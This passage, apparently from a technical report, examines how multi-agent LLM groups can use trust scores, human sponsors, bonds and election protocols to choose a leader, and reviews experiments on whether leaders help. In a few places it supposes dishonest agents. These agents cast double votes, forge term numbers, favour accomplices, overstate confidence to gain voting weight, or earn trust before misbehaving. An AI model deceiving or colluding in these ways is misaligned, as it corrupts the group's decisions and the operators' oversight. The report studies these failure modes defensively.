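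The threat of a penalty also may not change an agent's behaviour. Kolt (2026), who applies the law of human agents and their principals to AI, argues that incentives, monitoring and enforcement might not work on agents that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. A person who guarantees a friend's loan checks the friend's finances because she doesn't want to lose her savings. But a language model may not become more careful when its score is at risk, unless its training or instructions lead it to protect that score.

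The penalty still gives the company information, because A's next recommendation deserves less weight after F's violation. But a separate record of A's recommendations would work better than a deduction from A's general score. Then a deleted test wouldn't make B the leader.

The toolkit also can't yet carry out the whole penalty. Under Microsoft's *Agent Hypervisor Execution Control* (2026), a draft specification, a violation can put an agent in quarantine for five minutes by default. The reference software records the quarantine but doesn't enforce it, so F could keep working. The specification also requires a sponsor's attestation for some temporary promotions.

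### Bonds and subcontractors

A's lost points don't compensate anybody for the damage. Sharma (2026), in *PACT*, an experimental draft for contracts between agents, uses money instead. The buyer deposits the price, the seller deposits a bond, and a neutral service holds both while a verifier checks the work. The bond has to be large enough that cheating doesn't pay:

bond ≥ price × (1 − q) / q + amount paid before the check

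Here q is the probability that someone detects and proves the cheating in time. A seller that delivers worthless work saves at most the full price, assuming it wouldn't have taken the job at a loss. With probability q, it loses the bond and any part of the price the buyer hasn't yet paid. The formula makes this expected loss at least as large as the saving.

Sharma's sample contract has a price of $180 and a bond of $18. With no payment before the check, that bond is enough to deter cheating only if at least 91% of cheating is detected. If only half is detected, the bond has to equal the price. The same reasoning applies to vouching, where a stake of 120 points deters little if the company rarely notices deleted tests.

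Suppose a customer hires A for $180, and A subcontracts parts of the job to C and D, each of which accepts liability of up to $60. If C fails, C's bond helps compensate A, but A still owes the customer the full remedy under the main contract. This rule prevents A from passing the whole job to a fake subcontractor with a tiny bond and offering the customer only that bond when the work fails. C and D together cover at most $120, so A is liable for the remaining $60. A also can't recover its own bond until both subcontracts are closed.

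This arrangement avoids part of the tracing problem that Srinivasan describes. The customer can claim against A without finding out which subcontractor made the mistake, and A has to sort that out with C and D.

The protection is still limited because compensation comes out of the bond. Suppose the verifier wrongly approves the work and A receives its $180. If someone proves a day later, before the service returns the bond, that the work was bad, the customer recovers at most $18 through the contract. Sharma leaves losses above the agreed cap to remedies outside the contract. A may therefore still need someone who can pay for losses the bond doesn't cover.

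### Should an unsponsored agent lead?

The case for making sponsorship a condition of leadership has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Someone must answer for the harm a leader causes.
2. An agent cannot do so.
3. A sponsor can.
4. So an agent without a sponsor should not lead.

Answering for harm can mean explaining it, stopping it or bearing the loss. The first premise is convincing when a leader assigns work on payment code, because a bad instruction can affect every member of the group and then every customer. The premise matters less when the group is sorting old log files from a backup, because the worst outcome is having to start again.

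The second premise is only partly true. An agent can describe what it did, though perhaps wrongly, and it can pay compensation from a bond that somebody else has funded. But nobody can sue or dismiss it with the same effect as suing or dismissing a person.

Most of the trouble is with the third premise. A sponsor who spent a full 40-hour week on 500 agents would have less than five minutes for each. South (2025) warns in *Identity Management for Agentic AI* that people who face thousands of authorisation requests will approve them by reflex. This sponsor could still take the blame and disable an agent after an alarm, but could hardly explain what the agent had been doing. The company could limit how many leaders one person sponsors, since a leader's mistakes spread furthest.

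A sponsor may also have plenty of time but not understand the work. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) lists four components of effective oversight: knowledge of what the system can do, sufficient observation of its actions, meaningful control and timely intervention. People who lack the authority or resources to provide this oversight risk becoming "liability sponges", who take the blame for failures they couldn't have prevented. Entra sponsors can easily end up in this position, for example when a manager inherits agent A from someone who has left. The manager can disable A but may not know when to. Before letting A lead, the company could ask A's sponsor to explain the agent's job and practise shutting it down. It could also require a technical owner for each leader.

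Group sponsors solve some of these problems. Entra allows up to 100 sponsors for an agent, including up to five groups, so somebody may be available when A goes wrong at night. But each member may assume that another is watching. AgentMesh has only one field for the sponsor's email address, though it could hold the address of a shared mailbox. For a leader, it would be better to name one person who must respond first, with the group as backup. The organisation can pay compensation either way.

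Finally, suppose agent G has a score of 950 but no sponsor. The three premises don't rule out G as leader, because someone else might answer for it. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) analyses liability through the relationship between an agent and the principal that delegates to it. If the company puts G to work, it is already G's principal, and customers can complain to it even if G's record names no employee. A sponsor inside the company mainly adds a person who knows G and can act quickly.

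The condition matters more between companies. If G came from an unknown developer and damaged another firm's system, that firm might have nobody to hold responsible. The condition is also worth enforcing inside a company if the leader can do irreversible damage.

If 2% of G's plans failed and 5% of A's did, excluding G and choosing A would mean three more failures in every hundred plans. Finding G a sponsor would be better, and inside one company that might take only a few minutes. But if sponsors are that easy to find, requiring one excludes almost no agents, and having one shows little about the agent. The value of sponsorship then depends on what the sponsor does.

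### Connections and merit

A trust score estimates how likely an agent is to fail, while a sponsor affects what happens when it does, so it is better to record them separately. *AGTP Trust and Verification Specification* (Hood, 2026) does this by giving each agent an identity tier alongside its behaviour score. An earlier version of the draft, posted with the IETF in June, calls the tiers verified, organisation-asserted and experimental, and makes some kinds of authority depend on how the agent's identity was verified.

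Microsoft's tutorial mixes the two. Its risk score gives a 25% weight to identity, which includes the sponsor's status. An advantage of 40 points out of 100 on identity would therefore cancel a 100-point lead in the total, which is the size of A's lead over B, even though a well-verified sponsor wouldn't make B any better at dividing work.

Vouching can also favour connections less visibly. Suppose F and another newcomer, H, are equally capable and both start at 500, but A knows F's supplier and vouches only for F. F may now edit code, while H may only read it. If F behaves well this time, after a month it might have 50 successful edits and H none. Any sensible score would then rank F higher for coding, and the ranking would seem to reflect merit although it began with a connection. The company could prevent much of this by giving all newcomers the same supervised trial tasks.

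If human sponsors could only pass or fail an agent, their status would not affect its ranking. The company could also keep a pool of sponsors who take on new agents in order of arrival, so that a small supplier's agent has the same chance as one from a well-known firm. Either measure would discard some information, because a recommendation can reflect knowledge that isn't in the records. How much a recommendation reveals depends partly on what the sponsor would lose by being wrong. If she loses nothing when the agent fails, her support may show only that she knows its developers.

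## Leader election among agents

Scores and sponsorship decide which agents may lead, but in the company's group both A and B qualify, so an election must choose between them. The group can have at most one leader at a time, since two could give C contradictory orders about the payment code. It must also get a leader eventually, or nobody will assign the work. Either requirement is easy to meet alone, by electing nobody or by making every agent a leader. Meeting both is difficult when agents crash and messages arrive late.

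### Elections that ignore merit

In the bully algorithm, which Garcia-Molina described in 1982, the agent with the highest identification number wins the election. Suppose the company numbered its agents in the order it installed them, from 1 for A to 5 for E, and E is the leader. If E crashes, the election runs as follows.

1. B notices that E no longer replies and sends an election message to every agent with a higher number, which means C, D and E.
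2. C and D reply, so B drops out and waits.
3. C and D send the same message to the agents above them. C gets a reply from D and drops out.
4. D gets no reply from E within the time limit and announces that it is the leader.

D is now the leader, although its trust score is 400 and A's is 900. When E restarts, it holds a new election and takes the position back, which is why this is called the bully algorithm. The procedure relies on every working machine replying within the time limit. If E was only slow and had not crashed, the group could have two leaders for a while.

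Raft, which Diego Ongaro and John Ousterhout published in 2014, reduces that danger by requiring a leader to win a majority of votes. It divides time into numbered terms, each with at most one leader, although a leader from an earlier term may not yet have detected its replacement. The leader keeps sending short messages, called heartbeats, to show that it is working. Every other agent runs a timer of random length, typically a fraction of a second, and restarts it at each heartbeat.

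Suppose A leads in term 7 and goes silent. C's timer runs out first, so C starts term 8, votes for itself and asks the others for their votes. Each agent may vote only once per term, and it votes for the first candidate whose record of the group's decisions is at least as up to date as its own. C becomes leader if it gets three of the five votes. Two candidates can't both get three votes in the same term, because some agent would have to vote twice. If the votes split and no candidate gets three, the timers run out again and term 9 begins. Repeated splits are unlikely because the timer lengths are random.

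Merit plays almost no part in either procedure. C won because its timer was short, and Raft requires only that a candidate have an up-to-date record. This makes sense for machines that all run the same program, since any of them can do the leader's job.

Neither procedure can guarantee a leader at all times. *Reputation-Based Leader Election under Partial Synchrony* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2025) recounts a classic proof that no deterministic procedure can guarantee agreement if messages may take arbitrarily long and even one machine may fail. Designers therefore usually rule out two leaders in the same term and accept that the group may have none while the network is unreliable. This is the right priority for work on payment code, because two leaders could damage the code, while an hour without a leader delays some repairs.

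### When participants may lie

Raft, like the bully algorithm, is designed for machines that fail by going silent, but an AI agent can also send false messages. Suppose A and B are both candidates, and E dishonestly sends its vote to both. If C votes for A and D votes for B, each candidate counts three votes, including its own, and concludes that it has won.

Engineers call such failures Byzantine, and the standard defence is to require a larger majority. With five agents and at most one liar, a leader needs four votes. Any two groups of four share at least three agents, at least two of whom are honest and vote only once, so two candidates cannot both win. In general, tolerating f liars takes at least 3f + 1 agents, so five agents can tolerate only one liar, the same as four, and tolerating two takes seven. The larger majority also makes deadlock more likely, because if E refuses to vote,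 A, B, C and D must all agree.

These rules stop the group from splitting, but Liu and colleagues point out that a procedure could always produce a single leader on time and still pick a dishonest one every time. They therefore add a third requirement that, over a long enough series of rounds, at least a fixed share must have an honest leader whom all the honest machines recognise. In a group of four with one liar, taking turns gives a share of three quarters.

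Trust scores can raise that share, but they can't guarantee that it reaches 100%. A dishonest machine can earn a good score by behaving well, and Liu and colleagues note that an honest one can look dishonest when the network delays its messages.

Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Weighted Byzantine Fault Tolerance Consensus Driven Trusted Multiple Large Language Models*, apply weighted votes to a network of language models. The model that receives a user's question becomes the leader, so there is no contest for the position. It writes an answer and sends it to the other models. Each of them writes its own answer and votes for the leader's unless it judges its own to be better. The leader's answer passes if its supporters, including the leader, hold more than two thirds of the voting weight, and a second round of votes confirms the result. Each model's weight depends on its share of the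 group's answer quality and its share of the group's trust:

weight = α × quality share + β × trust share, where α + β = 1

The leader sets these weights from the previous round, so a dishonest leader could favour its accomplices unless the others check the calculation.

Luo and colleagues had 15 volunteers rate answers from ten models. Satisfaction with the weighted network was 20.5% higher than with a single model and 8.8% higher than with a network that lacked the voting procedure. In a separate test on 20 traffic accidents, the instructions the network chose scored 92.25 out of 100, compared with 86 to 88 for the individual models. All the models in that test started with equal trust. In the security simulations, trust values came from assumed probability distributions, not the models' behavior. The results therefore support combining several models' answers but give little evidence that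 trust scores can identify dishonest models.

### Three ways to use trust scores

The company can use its scores as a threshold, as a ranking or as voting weight.

| Use of the score | Procedure for A to E | Leader |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | A and B qualify, and a timer or a rota decides | A or B, each about half the time |
| Ranking | The highest qualifying score wins | A |
| Voting weight | Each agent's vote counts as much as its score | A or B, depending on the votes |

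With a threshold, A's extra 100 points give it no advantage over B. Liu and colleagues use this method for the servers of a distributed database. Each machine starts with 1 point, and those with at least 1 point take turns as leader. A machine loses 1 point when it becomes leader and regains it if the group accepts its proposal. If its turn runs out of time, it loses one more point for each machine in the group. A machine that votes promptly for a successful proposal gains 1 point divided by the number of machines.

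In a group of 16, a machine can therefore lose 17 points for a failed turn, and earning them back takes 272 prompt votes. Scores can't fall below zero, so a machine with only 1 point loses that point and is eligible again after 16 prompt votes. The penalty is therefore lightest for machines with low scores. A machine with 40 points could fail twice in a row and remain eligible. Even so, in tests on 16 servers, some of them misbehaving, the method achieved up to 4.2 times higher throughput than the alternatives. If no machine qualifies, the rule gives every machine a point and repeats the selection, whereas the company in the example calls in a human.

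The company can also apply the threshold to a cautious estimate, like the one in the section on scoring. For high-stakes decisions, *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* uses the lower end of a 95% confidence interval for an agent's success rate. Its formula gives a lower end of 0.60 for an agent with 9 successes in 10 tasks, and 0.83 for one with 90 in 100. If the threshold were 0.7, only the agent with the longer record would be eligible for election.

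Ranking works like the bully algorithm but uses trust scores instead of identification numbers. It needs no votes, but all agents must use the same scores. Suppose A loses 120 points because a newcomer it vouched for misbehaved, and so falls below B. If C has A's new score and D has the old one, C will follow B and D will follow A. The company can prevent this by publishing one signed list of scores at the start of each election.

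Voting weight changes the balance of power the most. The five agents' trust scores add up to 3,000, so a candidate needs more than 1,500 to win. A and B together hold 1,700, so they win every vote on which they agree, even if C, D and E all oppose them. If each agent has one vote instead, C, D and E together have a majority and can choose between A and B, whatever those two prefer.

Weighting matters much less if A and B compete and each votes for itself. C, D and E can then vote in eight ways, and weighting changes the outcome in only one of them, where C backs A while D and E back B. With equal votes, B wins three to two, but the weighted vote is a tie at 1,500 each.

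The company needs a rule for such ties. In *Voting Protocols as Coordination Mechanisms for Role-Constrained Multi-Agent Tutoring Systems*, Qiu and Gill (2026) had four agents vote on which reply to give a simulated student. If the vote was tied, the agents discussed and voted once more, and a fixed order of priority settled any remaining tie. They needed this order in 10% of final votes when each agent had a single vote, but in only 3% when each could divide 25 points among the proposals. The voting rule also affected which agent won. The agent that prompted students to reflect on their reasoning won 48% of turns under the 25-point rule and 19% when the agents ranked the proposals. The company could break a tie between A and B by choosing whichever has the higher score.

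If the group also has to withstand liars, a leader needs more than two thirds of the weight, or more than 2,000. A and B then need C or D as well, and no agent can block a decision alone. The group can tolerate any liars who together hold less than a third of the weight, such as D and E. With five equal votes, it couldn't tolerate two liars. But if E left, A's 900 would be a third of the remaining 2,700, and A could block every election by refusing to vote. With four equal votes, the other three agents could still elect a leader without A.

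### The case for unequal votes

Equal votes waste information when some voters are much better judges than others. Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush worked out the best weights in 1982. They considered a group that chooses between two answers, one of which is right. If both answers are equally likely at the outset and the voters judge independently, the best weight for a voter is

weight = ln(p / (1 − p))

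where p is the voter's chance of being right. A voter with p = 0.9 gets 2.20, one with 0.6 gets 0.41, and one who only guesses gets 0.

Suppose the best voter is right 90% of the time and four others are each right 60% of the time. A majority vote with equal weights is right about 79% of the time. If the best voter is right, the majority is right if at least two of the others are also right, which has a probability of 0.82. If the best voter is wrong, at least three of the others must be right, which has a probability of 0.48. The total is 0.9 × 0.82 + 0.1 × 0.48 = 0.79.

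With the best weights, the group is right 90% of the time, because the best voter decides alone. Its weight of 2.20 exceeds the others' combined 1.62. If the best voter chooses X and all the others choose Y, X is still more likely to be right. The best voter's choice puts the odds at 9 to 1 in favour of X. Each of the other votes multiplies the odds of Y by 1.5, and together they multiply them by about 5.1. That leaves X ahead by 9 to 5.1, a probability of 64%. The weights are logarithms of these odds, so adding weights is equivalent to multiplying odds. Six voters with an accuracy of 0.6 would outweigh the best one if they all agreed.

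Using p itself as the weight in this example would always produce the same winner as equal votes, because the best voter and one ally would have only 1.5 of the total 3.3. A company that uses raw trust scores as weights could likewise miss most of the benefit of weighting. Putting the scores into the formula wouldn't solve this, because they aren't probabilities. D's 400 would become 0.4, which gives D a negative weight, so its support for an answer would count against that answer.

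The formula also requires the voters' accuracy on the question at hand. A may answer 90% of coding questions correctly and still be a poor judge of whether A or B would plan better, especially since A is one of the candidates. The company would need a record of how well each agent had judged leaders, and a small group would take a long time to build one. The case for weighting is therefore stronger for technical questions than for elections.

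Gou and Liu (2026) describe a weighted voting system, DySCo, in *Dynamic Trust-Aware Sparse Communication Topology for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Consensus*. Six agents discuss a problem, and each then supports an answer with a weight equal to its trust value multiplied by its stated confidence. The answer with the highest total wins. An agent can therefore gain influence by overstating its confidence. An agent with a trust value of 0.2 that claims complete confidence contributes 0.20, while one with a trust value of 0.3 that reports a confidence of 0.6 contributes 0.18.

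On school mathematics problems, DySCo was right 84.3% of the time, against 81.5% without trust weights, a difference of about eight questions in a set of 300. Trust also influences which agents exchange messages in DySCo, so the weighted vote may explain only part of the gain. All six agents ran on gpt-3.5-turbo, an old model, and the result may not hold for newer ones. Agents in DySCo also gain trust by agreeing with the majority, whether or not the majority is right. Gou and Liu warn that agents that are lucky or confident early may come to dominate.

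An agent that decides alone has to be good at weighing the others' answers. *AgentCDM* (Zhao, Zhao et al.) compared a single deciding agent with several voting rules on a broad test of knowledge. The deciding agent scored higher than a simple vote when the underlying model was Qwen-2-72B (72.1% to 68.6%), but lower with the much smaller Mistral-7B (50.9% to 59.9%).

### Agents that share a model

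Nitzan and Paroush's result assumes independent voters, but agents that run on the same model tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose the four weaker voters in the example are copies of one model and always give the same answer. A majority vote with equal weights is then right only 60% of the time, because the copies always outvote the best voter. The logarithmic weights still give 90%, but adding two more copies would lower accuracy to 60%, because the six copies' combined weight of 2.43 would exceed the best voter's 2.20. Real copies differ somewhat in their answers, so the effect would usually be smaller.

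*MiniRep* (2026), a reputation system for debates between agents, limits the influence of agents with the same underlying model. In a simple version, each model would get one share of the voting weight, and its copies would split it. This can give copies too little weight if they have different evidence. If one copy has run the tests and another has read the documentation, their votes together are worth more than one vote.

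Discussion before the vote also makes voters less independent. In Qiu and Gill's experiment, the proposal that led before the discussion lost the final vote in 56% to 70% of turns, depending on the voting rule. Some of these changes may have been improvements, since the agents also revised their proposals. But discussion can also spread a persuasive mistake. The company could record each agent's vote both before and after the discussion to see how much of the final agreement was independent.

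Telling the voters which agents share a model creates another problem. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) had groups of 9, 12 and 25 agents elect a leader. The agents came from three to five model families. In each round, every agent voted and sent a message to two others. To win, a candidate needed at least 75% of the votes (7 of 9, 9 of 12 or 19 of 25) within 20 rounds.

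When labels showed each agent's model family, agents tended to agree with members of their own family, though the task didn't reward this. The groups needed about 40% more rounds and 80% more text than they did without labels. Their success rates fell to 0.96, 0.86 and 0.85 times the rates without labels, in order of group size. The groups split along the labels even when the researchers shuffled the labels or replaced them with colours, so the models weren't simply recognising their own style of writing.

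In a variant with difficult science questions, the elected leader's answer counted as the group's. Groups with visible labels were right about 10% less often than groups without them. Del Giudice and colleagues recommend hiding the labels from the agents and keeping them in the software that coordinates the group. This fits well with MiniRep, where only the software that counts the votes needs to know which agents share a model.

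Trust scores are labels too, but Del Giudice and colleagues didn't test them. Agents might form groups around high and low scores as they did around colours, although a score, unlike a colour, carries information about the candidate. The company could show voters each candidate's record of relevant work and leave out its vendor and sponsor.

### Can language models hold an election?

Language models could also run the whole election by exchanging messages. *AGENTSNET* (Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, 2025) tested this in networks of 4, 8 and 16 agents, where each agent could write only to its neighbours. The agents exchanged messages for 2D + 1 rounds, where D is the number of steps between the two agents farthest apart, so information could cross the network and return. The researchers then asked every agent whether it was the leader, and the group succeeded if exactly one said yes.

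| Model | Successful elections |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Thinking | 98% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 96% |
| o4-mini | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 86% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 69% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 56% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 38% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 19% |

If n agents don't communicate and each claims the leadership with probability 1/n, exactly one does so about 40% of the time for these group sizes. Two of the ten models did worse than this baseline.

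Performance on the benchmark's five coordination tasks generally fell as groups grew. Grötschla and colleagues tested larger networks only with Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose results dropped to near zero on all five tasks at 100 agents. If each of 100 agents instead claimed leadership at random with a 1% chance, the group would still end up with a single leader 37% of the time.

The agents could have elected a leader every time if each had passed on the alphabetically first name it had heard. After D rounds, where D is the network's diameter, everyone would have known the winner. But the agents had to agree on a method first. Across the tasks, Grötschla and colleagues found that some groups agreed too late to carry out their plan, and some agents followed a plan without telling anyone. Agents also tended to believe what their neighbours told them, including mistakes, which would help a dishonest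 candidate.

The test is easier than a real election in some respects. None of the agents were dishonest, and they had no scores to compare. They also didn't have to name the winner, so a group could pass even if some members were wrong about which agent had won.

The models in the table date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones coordinate better on related tasks. *CypherMAS* (2026) tests whether 25 agents can pass messages reliably through a network, which this kind of election requires. GLM-5.2 was nearly perfect, and the much smaller Gemma 4 31B succeeded more than 85% of the time even when the agents formed a chain or a ring. Models below 27 billion parameters mostly failed. OpenAI's two gpt-oss models also scored near zero because they couldn't send several messages in one step. When an agent had two requests, it answered one and dropped the other, and the network stopped.

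*Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (2026) covers a task closer to choosing between A and B. When several agents wanted the same goal, each decided separately how to resolve the conflict. The agents agreed in the first round on more than 90% of conflicts with five of the seven models, but on only 71% and 61% with the other two, both Llama models.

Even 90% is too low, because ordinary software can run an election without this kind of error. The company should let software collect the votes, count them and announce the result. The models could still judge the candidates, since their judgement may be useful there. A reliable election does not show whether the group works better with the leader it elects.

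### Replacing a leader

The clearest reason for a new election is that the leader has stopped responding. Raft's timeouts of a fraction of a second would be too short for language models, which can spend minutes on a single step, and would remove A whenever a step took longer. The software around A could send the heartbeats instead, but it might keep sending them while A was stuck in a loop. The company could combine heartbeats with a deadline for progress, such as requiring A to assign or review some work every 30 minutes. Other reasons for an election are a score below the minimum, the loss of the sponsor, a new underlying model or the end of a fixed term.

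A faulty member can also cause needless elections. Suppose a network fault cuts E off from the group. E receives no heartbeats, so it keeps starting new terms and reaches term 40 while the others are still in term 7. When E reconnects, its higher term number forces A to step down, although A was working correctly. A common extension of Raft, called pre-vote, prevents this. Before E starts a new term, it must ask the others whether they would vote for it, and they refuse if they have recently heard from A.

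After an election, the old leader may not have received the result. Suppose A leads in term 7, and a network fault separates A and E from B, C and D, which elect B in term 8. A still acts as leader and instructs E to change a file. E makes the change because term 7 is the latest term it has on record.

The usual remedy is to mark every order, and all work based on it, with its term number. Members and the systems they work on then reject anything from a term earlier than the latest they have seen. If the code repository has already accepted work from term 8, it will reject E's change. This check fails if the old order arrives before any work from the new term, and it can't undo an email sent to a customer. For irreversible actions, the company could require the leader to get confirmation from a majority first. A could reach only E, so it would have just two of the five agents and couldn't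 go ahead. This requirement adds a round of messages to each such action.

A dishonest leader could put a false term number on its orders, so term numbers need proof. In Liu and colleagues' design, each election result comes with the signed votes behind it, so any machine can recount them.

B also has to decide what to do with valid orders that A gave before losing the leadership. C can finish its edit if A crashed, but if A was removed for suspicious conduct, C should stop until B has reviewed A's instructions.

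The last problem is that leadership can switch back and forth between agents with similar trust scores. Each change delays the work, because the new leader has to read the plan, the messages and the unfinished work. If the group used the bully algorithm with trust scores in place of identification numbers, the most trusted agent would take over again as soon as it recovered from a crash, even if its replacement was halfway through a difficult repair. Under Raft, the recovered agent returns as an ordinary member, which is better for long tasks.

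When scores decide the election, the company can require a challenger to be ahead by a clear margin. Chance alone typically moves an agent's total by about 14 points (see the section on scoring). If A and B are equally good and their scores vary independently, the gap between them typically varies by about 20 points. B would then be more than 10 points ahead about 31% of the time, but more than 50 points ahead only about 0.6% of the time. A margin of 50 would prevent most needless changes of leader. It would also keep A in office when B is slightly better, which could help to entrench A over many terms.

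A minimum term, such as one complete repair, also limits how often the leader changes, and the company can combine it with the margin. Regardless of the term or margin, the group should immediately replace a leader that has committed a serious violation or fallen below the minimum score.

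## Whether a leader improves a group's work

The case for a trust-weighted hierarchy rests on the claim that a group does better with a leader chosen for trust or merit than with no leader. If it doesn't, even a perfectly run election is a waste of time. Researchers have tested leaders they appointed or trained, and leaders the agents elected, but not leaders chosen by trust score, so the evidence covers only parts of the claim.

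Three comparisons are easy to confuse: the company's group under A with the same group without a leader, A with a leader picked at random (such as D), and electing A with appointing A. If the group works better under A than without a leader, the company still doesn't know whether ranking the agents was worthwhile, because D might have led just as well. Electing a leader can help only if the voters choose better than the company would, or if members are more willing to follow a leader they voted for.

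### What a leader has to do

*Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* (Masters, Vellanki and colleagues, 2025) proposes the "manager agent" as a research challenge. A human gives the manager a goal. The manager breaks it into tasks, assigns them to human and AI workers, tracks their progress, changes the plan when necessary and reports back. The human supervises but doesn't approve each decision.

They model the manager's job as a partially observable stochastic game, in which each participant has its own actions, its own aims and a limited view of the situation. The situation includes the tasks and their order, the workers, their messages, the finished work and the human's priorities among cost, speed and quality. The manager can inspect, add, remove or split tasks, and assign or message workers. It earns reward for finishing the work and loses some for breaking constraints.

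Much of the difficulty comes from A's limited view. A may see that C has marked an edit to the payment code as finished, but has to open C's log to find out whether C tested it. The human's priorities can also change without A noticing, and a worker may put its own task ahead of the group's goal.

Masters and colleagues tested GPT-5-based managers on 20 simulated workflows. The managers could complete the goal, respect the constraints or finish quickly, but they couldn't reliably do all three at once. Managing is therefore hard even for a capable model, though a group might still do better with an imperfect manager than with none.

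### A leader or none

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams in 260 configurations, using nine models and six sets of tasks. Every arrangement had the same total reasoning budget. In independent teams, the agents worked separately and the system combined their results without comparing them. In decentralised teams, the agents debated as peers. In centralised teams, a leader divided the work and checked the results. The leader ran on the same model as the other agents, so it was no more capable than they were.

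The table shows average success rates for five of the task sets. A few figures are calculated from the percentage changes Kim and colleagues report.

| Task | One agent | Independent team | Decentralised team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 61% | 63% |
| Web research | 32% | 21% | 35% | 32% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 56% | 66% | 62% |
| Software repairs | 52% | 44% | 49% | 51% |
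| Crafting in Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 33% | 28% |

Centralised teams beat independent ones on all five task sets, by about 9 points on average. But independent teams are a weak baseline, because their agents never see each other's work. Centralised teams were one or two points ahead of peers who debate on financial analysis and software repairs, and three to five points behind on the other three sets. The lead on software repairs means little, since each model attempted only 20 repairs. On the sixth set, made up of command-line tasks, centralised teams succeeded 28% of the time and single agents 34%.

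In the paper, centralised teams did 80.8% better than single agents on financial analysis, and decentralised teams did 74.5% better. Most of the gain therefore came from having several agents rather than from having a leader.

*Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand, 2026) isolated a leader's power to send work back. Teams of five agents (a researcher, an analyst, a writer, a critic and a manager) wrote reports on 43 gaming laptops, using product data and customer reviews. The experimenters randomly assigned 2026 models such as GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 to these roles. Each team wrote two reports on its laptop. The manager could order up to two revisions of one report but could only comment on the other.

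A panel of five models rated the reports slightly more useful when the manager could only comment than when it could order revisions (4.72 against 4.62 out of 5). Letting the manager order revisions increased the number of tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, by 51.5%. Two human raters preferred the reports without forced revisions in 21 of 39 choices, which is too close to confirm the panel's ratings.

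The difference arose during revision, since the writer's first drafts were statistically indistinguishable from the reports written without forced revisions. When the manager ordered a revision, the writer typically kept 88% of the text and added cautious words such as "may" and "could". In the 11 cases where the manager could order revisions but never did, the reports were no worse. The experiment is evidence against ordering rewrites on a matter of opinion. It did not test whether a manager is useful for dividing the work, because both versions of the team had one.

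*Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (Dochkina, 2026) compared two ways of assigning roles to agents. In the first, a coordinator gave every agent a role before the work began. In the second, the agents worked in a fixed order, and each read the finished work of those before it, then chose its own role or sat out. With 16 agents on complex tasks, the fixed order scored 12% to 14% higher than the coordinator for all three models tested. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, scored 0.875 out of 1 with the fixed order and 0.767 with the coordinator.

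However, the coordinator did better than no structure. In a pilot with eight agents using GPT-4.1 mini, it scored 0.64, while agents that all chose their roles at the same time scored 0.50, partly because they duplicated each other's roles. The fixed order is also slow. Sixteen agents working one after another need sixteen steps, whereas a coordinator can plan in one step and have the other agents work in parallel in the next. A coordinator that revised its plan as results came in might also have done better than Dochkina's, which planned everything in advance.

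### When leading helps

Kwak (2026), in *Leadership as Coordination Control*, studied when a leader helps. Three agents first answered a question separately, and their majority answer was the baseline. The leader was a set of rules rather than another agent. It could then accept answers, demand revisions or tell agents to explore alternatives. Kwak tried three styles of leadership with three models on four kinds of task, 36 combinations in all.

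Only two of the 36 were significantly better than the majority vote, both with Llama 4 Scout on questions about social norms. Only one of the two also beat a discussion without a leader, by 51.3% to 43.3%. Its rule was to reopen the discussion when the agents disagreed and close it once two of the three agreed.

Kwak splits a leader's effect into the mistakes it corrects and the mistakes it introduces:

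gain over the vote = P(majority wrong) × recovery − P(majority right) × breakage

Recovery is the share of wrong majority answers that the leader corrects, and breakage is the share of right ones it makes wrong. For the most successful style, recovery averaged 14% and breakage 4.1%. At those rates, the leader raises accuracy by 0.4 × 0.14 − 0.6 × 0.041, or about 3 percentage points, if the majority is wrong 40% of the time, but lowers it by about 2 points if the majority is wrong only 10% of the time. The leader breaks even when the majority is wrong about 23% of the time.

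According to Kwak, a leader helps only if the agents' first majority is often wrong, the agents are capable of finding the right answer, and they wouldn't find it through ordinary discussion. Disputed moral questions from an online forum failed the second condition because the "right" answer was whatever most forum users had voted for, which the agents couldn't work out by thinking harder. Difficult mathematics problems failed the third because free discussion was already correcting most of the mistakes. Google's Gemma model got 94.4% right after free discussion but only 85.6% with the style of leadership that had worked on social norms.

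All three conditions held in only one combination, so Kwak presents the account as a hypothesis. The evidence that leaders usually add nothing in such small teams is much stronger than the evidence about when they help. Each agent could also answer the questions alone, so the leader had no work to divide.

### A good leader or an arbitrary one

In *How to Train a Leader*, Estornell, Ton and colleagues (2025) trained one small model to lead three others, which they did not train. The members each propose a solution. The leader reads these and writes its own answer, which the members use to revise theirs, and this continues for five rounds. In the main phase of training, the leader practised on problems paired with the members' solutions and received a reward for correct answers and the right format.

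| Arrangement | General knowledge | Reasoning puzzles | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best debate without a leader | 77.1% | 79.9% | 72.0% |
| Untrained leader | 73.1% | 76.4% | 69.7% |
| Leader trained only to solve problems alone | 74.2% | 78.3% | 72.9% |
| Leader trained to lead | 78.2% | 88.2% | 76.2% |
| The same trained leader without a team | 75.7% | 85.5% | 72.9% |

Groups with an arbitrary leader did worse than leaderless groups on all three tests, while groups with a leader trained for the role did better. However, the last row shows that much of this advantage came from the trained leader being better at solving problems, and that having a team added only about three points.

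The middle row matters most for the company. A model trained to solve problems alone made a much weaker leader than one that had practised with other agents' solutions (78.3% against 88.2% on the puzzles). A likewise earned its 900 points through its own repairs, not by judging and combining others' work.

Making the best agent the leader also takes it away from other work. Kim and colleagues tested centralised teams that mixed strong and weak models on web research. In all three model families, teams with strong workers and a weak leader did better than those with a strong leader and weak workers. If this also holds for software, the company might get more out of A by letting it edit the payment code while B leads. The result may differ from that of Estornell and colleagues because the leader in their study solves the whole problem itself, while a leader that mainly divides the work depends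 more on what the workers deliver.

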